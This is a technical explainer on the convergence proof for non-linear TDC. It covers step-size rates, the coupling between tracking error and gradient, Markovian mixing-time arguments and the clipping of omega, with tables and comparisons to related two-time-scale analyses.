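Each term in the i.i.d. bound has a different cause. The term $T^{a-1}$ is $1/(T\alpha)$. The product $T\alpha$ limits how far $\theta$ can move over the whole run, so if it is small, $J$ may not fall much before the run ends. The term $T^{-b}$ is $\beta$, and it comes from noise, because every update moves $\omega$ towards a single noisy sample and $\omega$ never settles exactly. The term $T^{b-1}$ is $1/(T\beta)$, and it comes from a poor starting value for $\omega$, whose effect takes about $1/\beta$ updates to wear off.

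### The best step sizes

For large $T$, the term that shrinks most slowly determines the rate, so the i.i.d. bound falls like $T^{-r}$, where $r$ is the smallest of $1-a$, $b$ and $1-b$. Since $b$ and $1-b$ add up to 1, they cannot both exceed 1/2, and $1-a$ is at most 1/2 because $a$ is at least 1/2. The largest possible $r$ is therefore 1/2, and only $a = b = \tfrac12$ achieves it. This gives Corollary 1, in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both of order $1/\sqrt T$ and the expected squared gradient is $O(1/\sqrt T)$ for i.i.d. samples and $O(\log T/\sqrt T)$ for Markovian ones.

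(The restriction to $a \ge \tfrac12$ costs nothing. Because $b$ cannot exceed $a$, a smaller $a$ would also force $b$ below 1/2, and the noise term would then shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt T$.)

Other choices can be much worse. These are the sizes of the three terms for 100 million updates, with all constants left out:

| $a$ | $b$ | $T^{a-1}$ | $T^{-b}$ | $T^{b-1}$ | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
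| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | none |

With $a = \tfrac34$ the bound is about 100 times larger than at the best setting, and reaching 0.0001 would take $10^{16}$ updates instead of $10^8$. With $a = 1$ the bound does not shrink as $T$ grows, because $T$ steps of size $1/T$ always add up to the same total.

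Someone might still want $a = \tfrac34$ and $b = \tfrac12$ to separate the two time scales. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is then $T^{-1/4}$, which goes to zero, as the 2009 theorem requires. At the optimum of Corollary 1, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are of the same order, so the "two time scales" differ only by a constant factor. That factor still matters because Wang and colleagues, in their appendix, require $\alpha/\beta$ to stay below a problem-dependent constant that is at most 1.

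The rate improves when the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ doesn't have to vanish. Wang and colleagues contrast their analysis with earlier ones that lead to an error of order $\beta + \alpha/\beta$. Adding the unavoidable $1/(T\alpha)$ and balancing the three terms gives $a = \tfrac23$, $b = \tfrac13$ and a rate of only $T^{-1/3}$. At 100 million updates, $T^{-1/3}$ is about 22 times as large as $T^{-1/2}$.

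### The extra log T

Consecutive states of a trajectory resemble each other, so their noise averages out more slowly than that of independent samples. The slowdown depends on the mixing time $\tau$, the number of steps until the trajectory's state distribution is within a set distance of the stationary one, which the proof sets to $\beta$. Suppose the gap between the two distributions halves with every step. Getting within 0.001, the value of $1/\sqrt T$ for a million updates, then takes 10 steps, and getting within 0.0001, the value for 100 million, takes 14. The mixing time therefore grows like $\log T$, although the constant in front of the logarithm can be large in a slowly mixing system.

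The explicit Markovian bound in the appendix of Wang and colleagues has the order

$$\beta\tau + \frac{1}{T\beta} + \alpha\tau + \frac{1}{T\alpha},$$

which supports a slightly stronger result than the corollary. If both step sizes are of order $1/\sqrt{T\log T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, all four terms are of order $\sqrt{\log T}/\sqrt T$. For 100 million updates this replaces a factor of about 18 with one of about 4.

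### Why the output is a random iterate

Because $W$ is uniform, the expected squared gradient at $\theta_W$ is an average over the whole run:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_W)\|^2 = \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

The proof bounds the right-hand side. (The printed theorem omits the expectation sign on the left.) The idea of stopping at a random step comes from Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, who used it for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Returning the iterate with the smallest gradient would be at least as good, but samples give only estimates of the gradient norms, and estimating them at every step takes extra data. Stopping at a random step also halves the average length of a run, though Ghadimi and Lan say this was not their purpose.

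Practitioners normally keep the last iterate, but a bound on the average squared gradient does not guarantee that the gradient is small there. If the gradient were zero for the first 99% of a run, the squared gradient could still average 100 times the bound over the final 1%. Ordinary SGD has the same problem. *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues, 2025) proves a last-iterate rate of about $1/\sqrt T$ for convex problems, but *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Nonconvex Convergence of SGD* (Dutta, Bergou and colleagues, 2023) describes the non-convex case as open.

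Dutta and colleagues offer a partial remedy by showing that, given enough iterations, the last 5% of an SGD run must contain a nearly stationary point. A similar argument works for TDC. The last 5% of the steps can account for at most the entire sum above, so their average is at most 20 times the overall average. Since the bound falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, 400 times as many samples offset that factor. A user could then draw the output at random from only the last 5% of the run.

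The experiments by Wang and colleagues are mildly reassuring here, because they track the squared gradient at the current iterate rather than a random one. They used a sigmoid network with 23 parameters on two small, randomly generated decision processes, and the squared gradient fell towards zero over 40 trajectories.

### What an expectation means for one run

The expectation averages over both the random data and $W$, so an individual run can do worse than the bound. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $\lambda$ times its mean with probability at most $1/\lambda$, so the squared gradient at $\theta_W$ is at most ten times the bound in at least 90% of runs.

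Being 99% sure this way that the squared gradient is below some target requires a bound 100 times lower than the target, which takes 10,000 times as many samples as a bound equal to the target. Ghadimi and Lan call this dependence "rather pessimistic" and improve on it for ordinary SGD by making several independent runs, estimating the gradient at each output from fresh samples, and keeping the output with the smallest estimate. For 99% confidence, their formula gives eight runs. Wang and colleagues do not analyse such a procedure for TDC, where even estimating the gradient at a fixed $\theta$ requires a good estimate of $\omega(\theta)$.

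### A different run for each T

The step sizes depend on $T$, so the $1/\sqrt T$ rate describes separate runs, each with step sizes chosen for its own length, rather than the learning curve of a single run.

Suppose a user plans for a million updates, sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.001, and then continues to 100 million. The terms $1/(T\alpha)$ and $1/(T\beta)$ fall to 0.00001, but the noise term $\beta$ is still 0.001. Ignoring constants, the bound stays near 0.001, about ten times what it would have been with both step sizes set to 0.0001.

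A user who does not know $T$ in advance can run the algorithm in stages, each twice as long as the one before, and reset the step sizes for each stage. The theorem applies to every stage because it allows any starting point. Since $J$ is bounded under the theorem's conditions, a bad starting point cannot make the constant arbitrarily large. The stages together take less than twice as many samples as the last one.

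The 2009 theorem describes a single infinite run with shrinking step sizes. Neither theorem implies the other, because the 2021 theorem gives a convergence rate but does not establish that any single run converges.

### From the rate to numbers of samples

Each update uses one new transition, so $T$ counts both samples and updates. An earlier analysis of non-linear TDC by Tengyu Xu and Yingbin Liang instead uses a batch of samples for every update, and the batches must grow as the target accuracy becomes stricter. According to Wang and colleagues, that earlier bound stays constant as $T$ grows if the batch size is one.

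Papers in this area use $\varepsilon$ in two ways, which give very different sample complexities. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected squared gradient norm, setting $1/\sqrt T$ equal to $\varepsilon$ gives a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected norm, the expected squared norm has to reach $\varepsilon^2$, and the sample complexity is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. (This uses the fact that the mean of a quantity is never larger than the square root of the mean of its square.) For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the two conventions give 10,000 and 100 million samples. Wang and colleagues use the squared convention, as do Ghadimi and Lan.

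The same difference appears when a user collects more data:

| Samples multiplied by | Bound on squared gradient divided by | Bound on gradient norm divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

With i.i.d. samples, halving the bound on the norm therefore takes 16 times as much data, and dividing it by 10 takes 10,000 times as much. On a single trajectory, the logarithm makes the bound shrink slightly more slowly. Going from a million to 100 million samples divides $\log T/\sqrt T$ by 7.5 instead of 10. The logarithm increases the sample complexity by a factor of order $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ in either convention.

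This rate is slow, but it is the same order that Ghadimi and Lan obtained for ordinary SGD on non-convex problems, where every sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. TDC's estimates are biased because $\omega$ is always somewhat wrong, yet for i.i.d. samples this increases the bound by only a constant factor. Most of the slowness comes from noise, since gradient descent with exact gradients needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ steps to find a point with squared gradient norm $\varepsilon$.

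### What a small gradient leaves open

A small gradient means that $J$ is nearly flat at $\theta_W$, but $J$ itself can still be large there. The spiral example shows this, although it does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its $J$ is proportional to $e^{2\eta\theta}$, so the gradient is always $2\eta J$. A squared gradient of 0.0001 therefore corresponds to $J = 0.1$ when $\eta = 0.05$, and to $J = 1$ when $\eta = 0.005$. A nearly zero gradient also need not mean that a stationary point is close by, since the spiral has none at any finite $\theta$.

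The size of the gradient also depends on how the value function is parameterized. If we replace a parameter $\theta$ with $100u$ and treat $u$ as the parameter, the possible value functions and $J$ stay the same, but the squared gradient becomes 10,000 times as large. A target such as $\varepsilon = 0.01$ therefore has no fixed meaning across problems, or even across parameterizations of the same problem.

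The theorem also does not bound the distance between $V_\theta$ and the true value function $V^\pi$. The estimates can be wrong even where the MSPBE is zero. The theorem does not distinguish between minima, maxima and saddle points either, since the gradient is zero at all of them. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that TDC might approach saddle points, from which $J$ could still fall in some directions.

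## How is the bound proved?

If $\omega$ always equalled $\omega(\theta)$ and the samples were independent, TDC would be ordinary SGD on $J$, and the standard proof for non-convex SGD would apply. Wang and colleagues start from that proof and add a bound on the tracking error $z_t = \omega_t - \omega(\theta_t)$. For data from a single trajectory, they also add a way to handle the dependence between samples.

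Write $G_t(\theta,\omega)$ for the direction in which sample $t$ moves $\theta$, so that

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,G_t(\theta_t,\omega_t), \qquad G_t(\theta,\omega) = \rho\delta\phi - \gamma\rho\,\phi'(\phi^\top\omega) - h.$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the average of $G_t(\theta,\omega(\theta))$ over the stationary distribution is $-\tfrac12\nabla J(\theta)$. The letter $C$ stands for constants that do not depend on $T$ or the step sizes and can differ between formulas.

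### How much one update lowers J

The proof first needs $J$ to be smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most a constant $L_J$ times the distance moved. A smooth function can exceed its straight-line prediction only by a quadratic amount:

$$J(\theta+u) \le J(\theta) + \nabla J(\theta)^\top u + \tfrac{L_J}{2}\|u\|^2.$$

The earlier mini-batch analysis of non-linear TDC assumed this property, but Wang and colleagues derive it from their conditions on $V_\theta$ by checking that every factor in the formula for $\nabla J$ is bounded and changes at a bounded rate.

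Now let $u$ be the actual update, $\alpha G_t(\theta_t,\omega_t)$, and take expectations. With independent samples, the result is the descent inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] \le \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_t)] - \underbrace{\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2}_{\text{progress}} + \underbrace{\alpha L_g\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|\,\|z_t\|\big]}_{\text{wrong }\omega} + \underbrace{C\alpha^2}_{\text{noise and overshoot}}.$$

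The constant $L_g$ bounds how much the update direction $G_t$ changes per unit of change in $\omega$, so an error $z_t$ in $\omega$ changes $G_t$ by at most $L_g\|z_t\|$.

A noiseless example with one parameter shows where the progress and overshoot terms come from. Let $J(\theta) = \theta^2$, so the gradient is $2\theta$, $L_J = 2$, and an exact update moves $\theta$ by $-\alpha\theta$. Starting from $\theta = 3$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\theta$ falls to 2.7 and $J$ falls from 9 to 7.29. The progress term is 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 and the overshoot is 0.09, and their difference is the decrease in $J$, 1.71.

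Since $J$ is never negative, its total decrease over a run cannot exceed $J(\theta_0)$. That limits how often the gradient can be large. To use this, define the root-mean-square gradient $x$ and the root-mean-square tracking error $y$ over the run:

$$x^2 = \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2, \qquad y^2 = \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|z_t\|^2.$$

The theorem is a bound on $x^2$. Adding up the descent inequality over all $T$ updates and dividing by $\alpha T/2$ gives

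$$x^2 \le \frac{2J(\theta_0)}{T\alpha} + 2L_g\,xy + C\alpha,$$

where the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the average of $\|\nabla J\|\,\|z\|$ into $xy$.

With $y = 0$, this is the usual bound for SGD. Setting $\alpha = 1/\sqrt T$ makes both remaining terms of order $1/\sqrt T$, the rate Ghadimi and Lan obtained. With $y > 0$, the inequality allows $x$ to be as large as $2L_g y$ no matter how long the run is, so to get the SGD rate for TDC, the proof must show that $y^2$ also shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

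An experiment with linear TDC in *Two Time-scale Off-Policy TD Learning* (Xu, Zou and Liang, 2019) suggests that the tracking error also limits accuracy in practice. Xu, Zou and Liang ran the algorithm 500 times on a randomly generated problem with 500 states, using several pairs of constant step sizes. The larger step sizes gave faster progress at first, but $\theta$ then kept oscillating far from the solution. The pairs with larger errors in $\theta$ also had larger tracking errors.

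### How far ω lags behind its target

The vector $\omega(\theta_t)$ is a moving target for $\omega$. Subtracting the new target from both sides of the $\omega$ update gives a recursion for the tracking error:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \underbrace{\beta\,\phi\phi^\top z_t}_{\text{contraction}} + \underbrace{\beta\,b_t}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\omega(\theta_t) - \omega(\theta_{t+1})}_{\text{drift of the target}}, \qquad b_t = \big(\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega(\theta_t)\big)\phi.$$

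The contraction pulls $\omega$ towards its target. The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of $A_\theta$, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$, to be at least some $\lambda_v > 0$ at every $\theta$. On average, each update shortens $z$ by at least a fraction $\beta\lambda_v$. For example, with $\lambda_v = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, an initial error halves in about 690 updates if nothing else disturbs it.

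The noise $b_t$ averages to zero because $\omega(\theta_t)$ is defined as the point where the expected $\omega$ update is zero. Each noisy step still adds an amount of order $\beta^2$ to the squared error. The contraction takes about $1/(\beta\lambda_v)$ updates to remove each addition, so at any time the squared error contains roughly the last $1/(\beta\lambda_v)$ additions, and their total is of order $\beta$.

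Squaring the recursion and taking expectations gives, with only the main terms,

$$\mathbb{E}\|z_{t+1}\|^2 \le (1-2\beta\lambda_v)\,\mathbb{E}\|z_t\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_t^\top\big(\omega(\theta_t)-\omega(\theta_{t+1})\big)\big] + C\beta^2.$$

The drift term in the middle determines the convergence rate.

### Bounding the drift by the gradient

How fast the target moves depends on how sensitive $\omega(\theta) = A_\theta^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$ is to $\theta$. Wang and colleagues show that it changes by at most a constant $L_\omega$ times the change in $\theta$, and their formula for $L_\omega$ contains a term proportional to $1/\lambda_v^2$. The one-parameter case with $\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi] = 1$ illustrates why. When $A_\theta$ rises from 1 to 1.01, the target moves from 1 to 0.99, but when $A_\theta$ rises by the same amount from 0.1 to 0.11, the target moves from 10 to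 9.09, about 90 times as far.

The simplest bound on the drift uses only the fact that one update moves $\theta$ by at most $C\alpha$, so the target moves by at most $L_\omega C\alpha$. Xu and colleagues use this kind of bound for linear TDC on a single trajectory. With constant step sizes, their bound on the squared tracking error settles at order

$$\beta\log\tfrac1\beta + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

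The $\alpha/\beta$ term comes from a drift of order $\alpha$ per update, which accumulates over the roughly $1/\beta$ updates that $\omega$ takes to catch up. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink at the same rate, this term stays constant and the bound does not converge to zero, so analyses of this type require $\alpha/\beta\to 0$.

This bound is too loose near a stationary point. It allows for a target that moves in the same direction at every update, but when the gradient is small, most of the movement in $\theta$ is noise, which largely cancels. If $\alpha = \beta = 0.001$ and constants are ignored, a thousand movements of 0.001 in one direction add up to 1. In random directions they typically add up to about 0.03, for a squared error of about 0.001.

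To make use of the cancellation, Wang and colleagues express the drift through the update that causes it. By the mean value theorem, $\omega(\theta_t)-\omega(\theta_{t+1})$ is approximately $-\alpha\nabla\omega(\theta_t)\,G_t(\theta_t,\omega_t)$, where $\nabla\omega$ is the matrix of derivatives of the target. They then split the update direction into

$$G_t(\theta_t,\omega_t) = \underbrace{-\tfrac12\nabla J(\theta_t)}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{\big[G_t(\theta_t,\omega(\theta_t)) + \tfrac12\nabla J(\theta_t)\big]}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{\big[G_t(\theta_t,\omega_t) - G_t(\theta_t,\omega(\theta_t))\big]}_{\text{effect of the wrong }\omega}.$$

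The sampling noise averages to zero given everything before update $t$, so it drops out of the expected drift term. (Strictly, the mean value theorem evaluates $\nabla\omega$ at a point between $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, which depends on the sample. Moving it back to $\theta_t$ costs a term of order $\alpha^2$, because $\nabla\omega$ also changes at a bounded rate.)

The error in $\omega$ has an effect of at most $L_g\|z_t\|$, so it adds at most $2\alpha L_\omega L_g\|z_t\|^2$ to the squared error. The contraction removes $2\beta\lambda_v\|z_t\|^2$, which exceeds this increase if $\alpha/\beta$ is small enough.

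For the gradient part, the inequality $ab \le a^2 + b^2/4$ gives

$$\alpha L_\omega\|z_t\|\,\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\| \le \alpha L_\omega\|z_t\|^2 + \tfrac{\alpha L_\omega}{4}\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

Collecting the terms yields the tracking-error recursion

$$\mathbb{E}\|z_{t+1}\|^2 \le (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\|z_t\|^2 + \frac{\alpha L_\omega}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2 + C\beta^2,$$

where $q$ is approximately $2\beta\lambda_v - \alpha L_\omega(2L_g+1)$. The contraction is now slightly weaker, but the systematic drift of the target is proportional to the squared gradient and vanishes along with it. Adding up over the run and dividing by $qT$ gives

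$$y^2 \le \frac{\|z_0\|^2}{Tq} + \frac{\alpha L_\omega}{4q}\,x^2 + \frac{C\beta^2}{q}.$$

If $\alpha/\beta$ stays below a suitable constant, $q$ is of order $\beta$. The squared tracking error is then of order $1/(T\beta) + (\alpha/\beta)x^2 + \beta$, so the earlier $\alpha/\beta$ term is now multiplied by $x^2$.

That factor accounts for the improvement in the rate. The table compares three ways of treating the drift for independent samples. Its last column gives the bound on the squared gradient for 100 million updates, ignoring constants.

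| Treatment of the drift | Long-run squared tracking error | Best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Rate | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bound | $\beta + \alpha/\beta$ | $T^{-2/3}$, $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ | 0.0022 |
| Constant bound, used more carefully | $\beta + \alpha^2/\beta^2$ | $T^{-3/5}$, $T^{-2/5}$ | $T^{-2/5}$ | 0.00063 |
| Gradient-based bound | $\beta + (\alpha/\beta)x^2$ | $T^{-1/2}$, $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | 0.0001 |

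The middle row keeps the constant bound on the drift but also uses the fact that the drift has less effect when $z$ is already small. Xu and colleagues come close to this squared ratio for decreasing step sizes by repeatedly inserting their bound on the tracking error into its own derivation. The ratio still has to go to zero.

Linear two time-scale methods can avoid a vanishing ratio in another way, through a linear change of variables that asymptotically separates the fast variable from the slow one. Wang and colleagues cite Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004) and Kaledin and colleagues (2020) for this approach. Such a transformation is hard to construct for non-linear updates, so the TDC proof leaves the two variables coupled.

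Later work on non-linear methods also allows a constant step-size ratio. *$O(1/k)$ Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) covers step sizes that both shrink like $1/k$, and bounds the mean squared distance to the solution by $O(1/k)$ after $k$ updates. This is much faster than $1/\sqrt T$, but it relies on contraction towards a single solution, whereas the MSPBE of a non-linear value function can have many stationary points.

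### Solving for the gradient

So far the argument looks circular, because the bound on $x$ contains $y$ and the bound on $y$ contains $x$. To resolve this, write the tracking bound as $y^2 \le n + rx^2$, where $r = \alpha L_\omega/(4q)$ and $n$ contains everything that does not involve the gradient. Then $y \le \sqrt n + \sqrt r\,x$, and the descent bound becomes

$$x^2 \le \frac{2J(\theta_0)}{T\alpha} + C\alpha + 2L_g\sqrt n\,x + 2L_g\sqrt r\,x^2.$$

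If $2L_g\sqrt r$ is at most 1/2, the last term is no more than half of the left-hand side. Subtracting it and doubling everything leaves

$$x^2 \le Vx + U, \qquad V = 4L_g\sqrt n, \qquad U = \frac{4J(\theta_0)}{T\alpha} + C\alpha.$$

Since $Vx \le \tfrac12V^2 + \tfrac12x^2$, it follows that

$$x^2 \le V^2 + 2U.$$

The term $V^2$ comes from the tracking error and is of order $1/(T\beta) + \beta$. The term $U$ is of order $1/(T\alpha) + \alpha$, the same as for SGD. Because $\alpha$ is at most of order $\beta$, their sum is of order $1/(T\alpha) + 1/(T\beta) + \beta$, which is the i.i.d. part of Theorem 1.

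The algebra also shows why the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ has to be small but need not go to zero. If $2L_g\sqrt r$ were 1 or more, the inequality would hold for every $x$ and so give no information. Intuitively, a gradient moves the target, the moving target causes a tracking error, and the tracking error disturbs the descent that should reduce the gradient. The proof works if this feedback loop has a gain below 1, and a small constant ratio is enough to ensure that.

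Wang and colleagues give an explicit limit on $\alpha/\beta$ in their appendix, but it is too large. They choose it to make $q$ positive and state that the requirement on $r$ then holds. This does not follow, because $r$ is proportional to $\alpha/q$ and becomes very large when $q$ is barely above zero. A smaller constant limit on $\alpha/\beta$ repairs the argument and leaves the rate unchanged.

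The $\beta$ term in the bound may be pessimistic, because bounding the effect of the tracking error $z$ by $L_g\|\nabla J\|\,\|z\|$ amounts to assuming that $z$ always pushes $\theta$ in the worst direction. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Sarkar and Aggarwal, 2026) analyses a simplified model with one stable solution and noise that averages to zero given the past. It splits the effect of the tracking error on the slow variable into a linear part and a remainder. The linear part mostly cancels over time because the tracking error fluctuates around zero.

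The remainder can slow convergence because a quantity like $|z|$ is positive whichever way $z$ points, so it does not average out to zero. Sarkar and Aggarwal use a slow step size of order $1/k$ and a fast one of order $k^{-a}$, with $a$ between 1/2 and 1. They prove that a remainder like $|z|$ can keep the squared error of the slow variable from falling faster than order $k^{-a}$. If the remainder is quadratic, the squared error still falls like $1/k$.

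TDC belongs to the milder kind, because $\omega$ enters $G_t$ at most quadratically, through the curvature term $h$. The model does not cover TDC's non-convex objective, so this is only an analogy. A sharper proof along these lines might permit a larger $\beta$, but it would not improve on the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, because SGD's $1/(T\alpha)$ and $\alpha$ terms would remain.

### Samples from one trajectory

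The i.i.d. proof drops terms that average to zero given the past: the sampling noise in $G_t$, the noise $b_t$, and the difference between $\phi\phi^\top$ and its mean $A_\theta$. On a single trajectory, these averages are generally not zero, because $s_t$ depends on $s_{t-1}$, which has also influenced $\theta_t$ and $\omega_t$. In the machine example, an update from a broken day is always followed by a sample from a working day.

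A non-linear value function complicates the proof further, because both $\phi\phi^\top$ and the tangent plane change with $\theta_t$ and so depend on the whole trajectory so far.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by comparing the current sample with an older parameter. Let $f(\theta, O_t)$ be any of the troublesome terms, where $O_t$ is the transition observed at time $t$ and the stationary average of $f$ is zero for every fixed $\theta$. For a lag of $\tau$ steps,

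$$\mathbb{E}f(\theta_t,O_t) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}f(\theta_{t-\tau},O_t)}_{\text{small if the chain has mixed}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_t,O_t) - f(\theta_{t-\tau},O_t)\big]}_{\text{small if }\theta\text{ has hardly moved}}.$$

The older parameter $\theta_{t-\tau}$ depends only on the data up to time $t-\tau$. After $\tau$ more steps, the state is almost independent of that data, so its distribution given the data is close to the stationary one, under which $f(\theta_{t-\tau},\cdot)$ averages to zero. Over those $\tau$ steps, $\theta$ moves by at most $C\alpha\tau$, and $f$ changes at a bounded rate in $\theta$. A longer lag brings the state's distribution closer to stationary but lets $\theta$ move further.

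The right lag depends on how quickly the state forgets. Wang and colleagues assume geometric ergodicity: from any starting state, the distribution after $t$ steps is within $m\kappa^t$ of the stationary one, for some $m > 0$ and some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. They measure the distance by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The mixing time $\tau_\beta$ is the smallest $t$ for which $m\kappa^t \le \beta$. Taking logarithms,

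$$\tau_\beta = \left\lceil\frac{\log(m/\beta)}{\log(1/\kappa)}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

With $m = 1$, $\kappa = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the fraction is 4.605/0.105 = 43.7, so $\tau_\beta$ is 44 steps. Dividing $\beta$ by 100 only doubles the mixing time, whereas moving $\kappa$ closer to 1 increases it a great deal:

| $\kappa$ | $\beta$ | $\tau_\beta$ | $\beta\tau_\beta$ |
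|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 88 | 0.0088 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 459 | 4.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 917 | 0.092 |

The machine under the coin-tossing operator mixes much faster. Its constants are $m = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, so $\tau_\beta$ for $\beta = 0.01$ is four days.

The last column matters because the proof requires $\beta\tau_\beta C_\phi^2 \le \tfrac14$, where $C_\phi$ is the largest possible length of $\phi$. If $C_\phi = 1$, a $\beta$ of 0.01 is too large for both values of $\kappa$ in the table. For $\kappa = 0.9$, the largest allowed $\beta$ is just under 0.005.

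The tracking error needs the same treatment, because $z_t$ also depends on recent states. Wang and colleagues show that over one mixing time it changes by at most

$$\|z_t - z_{t-\tau_\beta}\| \le 4\beta\tau_\beta\big(C_\phi^2\|z_t\| + C\big).$$

The right-hand side contains the current error $\|z_t\|$ instead of the older one, so it fits directly into the recursion. Terms such as $2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[z_t^\top b_t]$, which are zero for independent samples, are now of order $\beta^2\tau_\beta$. The recursion otherwise keeps its form, and it leads to

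$$y^2 = O\Big(\frac{1}{T\beta} + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,x^2 + \beta\tau_\beta\Big).$$

The stepping-back argument adds an error of order $\beta + \alpha\tau_\beta$ to the bound on $x^2$ in the descent inequality. The first $\tau_\beta$ updates have no parameter old enough to compare with, so the proof bounds their terms crudely, which adds an error of order $\tau_\beta/T$. Solving for $x$ as before gives the Markovian bound. When $\beta = T^{-b}$, $\log(1/\beta)$ equals $b\log T$, which gives the extra factor in the theorem.

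The logarithm may be a by-product of this technique. *Gaussian Approximation for Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2025) handles Markovian noise with the Poisson equation instead. For a function $f$ of the state whose stationary average is zero, one looks for a function $u$ with

$$u(s) - \mathbb{E}[u(s')\,|\,s] = f(s).$$

Each noise term then splits into

$$f(s_t) = \big(u(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[u(s_{t+1})\,|\,s_t]\big) + \big(u(s_t) - u(s_{t+1})\big).$$

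The first bracket has mean zero conditional on the past, like independent noise. The second nearly cancels when summed over time, because $-u(s_{t+1})$ at one step is followed by $+u(s_{t+1})$ at the next.

For TDC, $u$ would also depend on the parameters, so the terms would not cancel completely. Since each update moves the parameters only by order $\alpha$ or $\beta$, the remaining terms should be of that order too. Their constants would depend on how fast the chain mixes, but not on $T$. Wang and colleagues do not attempt such a proof.

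### Keeping ω in a ball

After each update, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues shortens $\omega$ to a fixed radius $R_\omega$ if it is longer. Papers call this step a projection, but "clipping" is less confusing because the step is unrelated to the projection in the MSPBE. The ball of radius $R_\omega$ is large enough to contain $\omega(\theta)$ for every $\theta$.

Clipping never increases the tracking error, because moving a point outside a ball to the nearest point of the ball brings it closer to every point inside, including the target. This justifies leaving clipping out of the recursion for $z$, as Wang and colleagues do. Xu and colleagues include the step in their proof for linear TDC, where they clip both $\theta$ and $\omega$.

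The proof needs clipping because of the curvature term $h = (\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega)\,\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\,\omega$. This term is quadratic in $\omega$, so its sensitivity to $\omega$ grows with the length of $\omega$. Without a limit on that length, there is no finite constant $L_g$, and the descent inequality and the gradient-based drift bound both depend on $L_g$. In linear TDC, $h$ is zero and $G_t$ is linear in $\omega$, so $L_g$ is finite without clipping.

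Wang and colleagues say that they clip $\omega_t$ only to obtain $L_g$, but their Markovian proof also needs $\omega_t$ to be bounded, because it bounds the length of $G_t(\theta_t,\omega_t)$ by a constant at every update. They do not need to clip $\theta$ because they assume bounds on $V_\theta$ and its derivatives that hold for every $\theta$.

The formula for the radius $R_\omega$ contains $1/\lambda_v$, and users rarely know $\lambda_v$. The proof still holds if the radius is too large, but $L_g$ grows with the radius and $V^2$ is proportional to $L_g^2$. Doubling the radius can therefore make the tracking part of the bound up to four times as large, and it also tightens the limit on $\alpha/\beta$.

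*Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for one class of algorithms with Markovian samples without clipping. It shows that both variables stay bounded and converge with probability one, even though each influences the other. According to the paper, earlier results for Markovian noise either clipped the variables, as Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) did, or did not allow each variable to influence the other.

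Earlier proofs usually tried to bound the fast variable by the current size of the slow one. Mahadevan and colleagues use a weaker relation, in which the largest slow variable seen so far takes the place of the current one. If $x_n$ is the fast variable and $y_n$ the slow one, then

$$\|x_n\| \le K\big(1 + \max_{i\le n}\|y_i\|\big)$$

for some $K$ that depends on the run but not on $n$. They then rescale both variables by their largest size so far and show that growth without limit would contradict the stability of the rescaled system. As an application, they prove that off-policy linear TDC converges when it uses eligibility traces, which are running sums that let one TD error update the estimates of earlier states as well.

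Their theorem does not apply directly to non-linear TDC. It requires updates that change at a bounded rate in both variables, and the quadratic curvature term violates this. It also assumes a single stable solution that attracts the average dynamics from every starting point. It requires the ratio of the slow to the fast step size to go to zero and gives no convergence rate.

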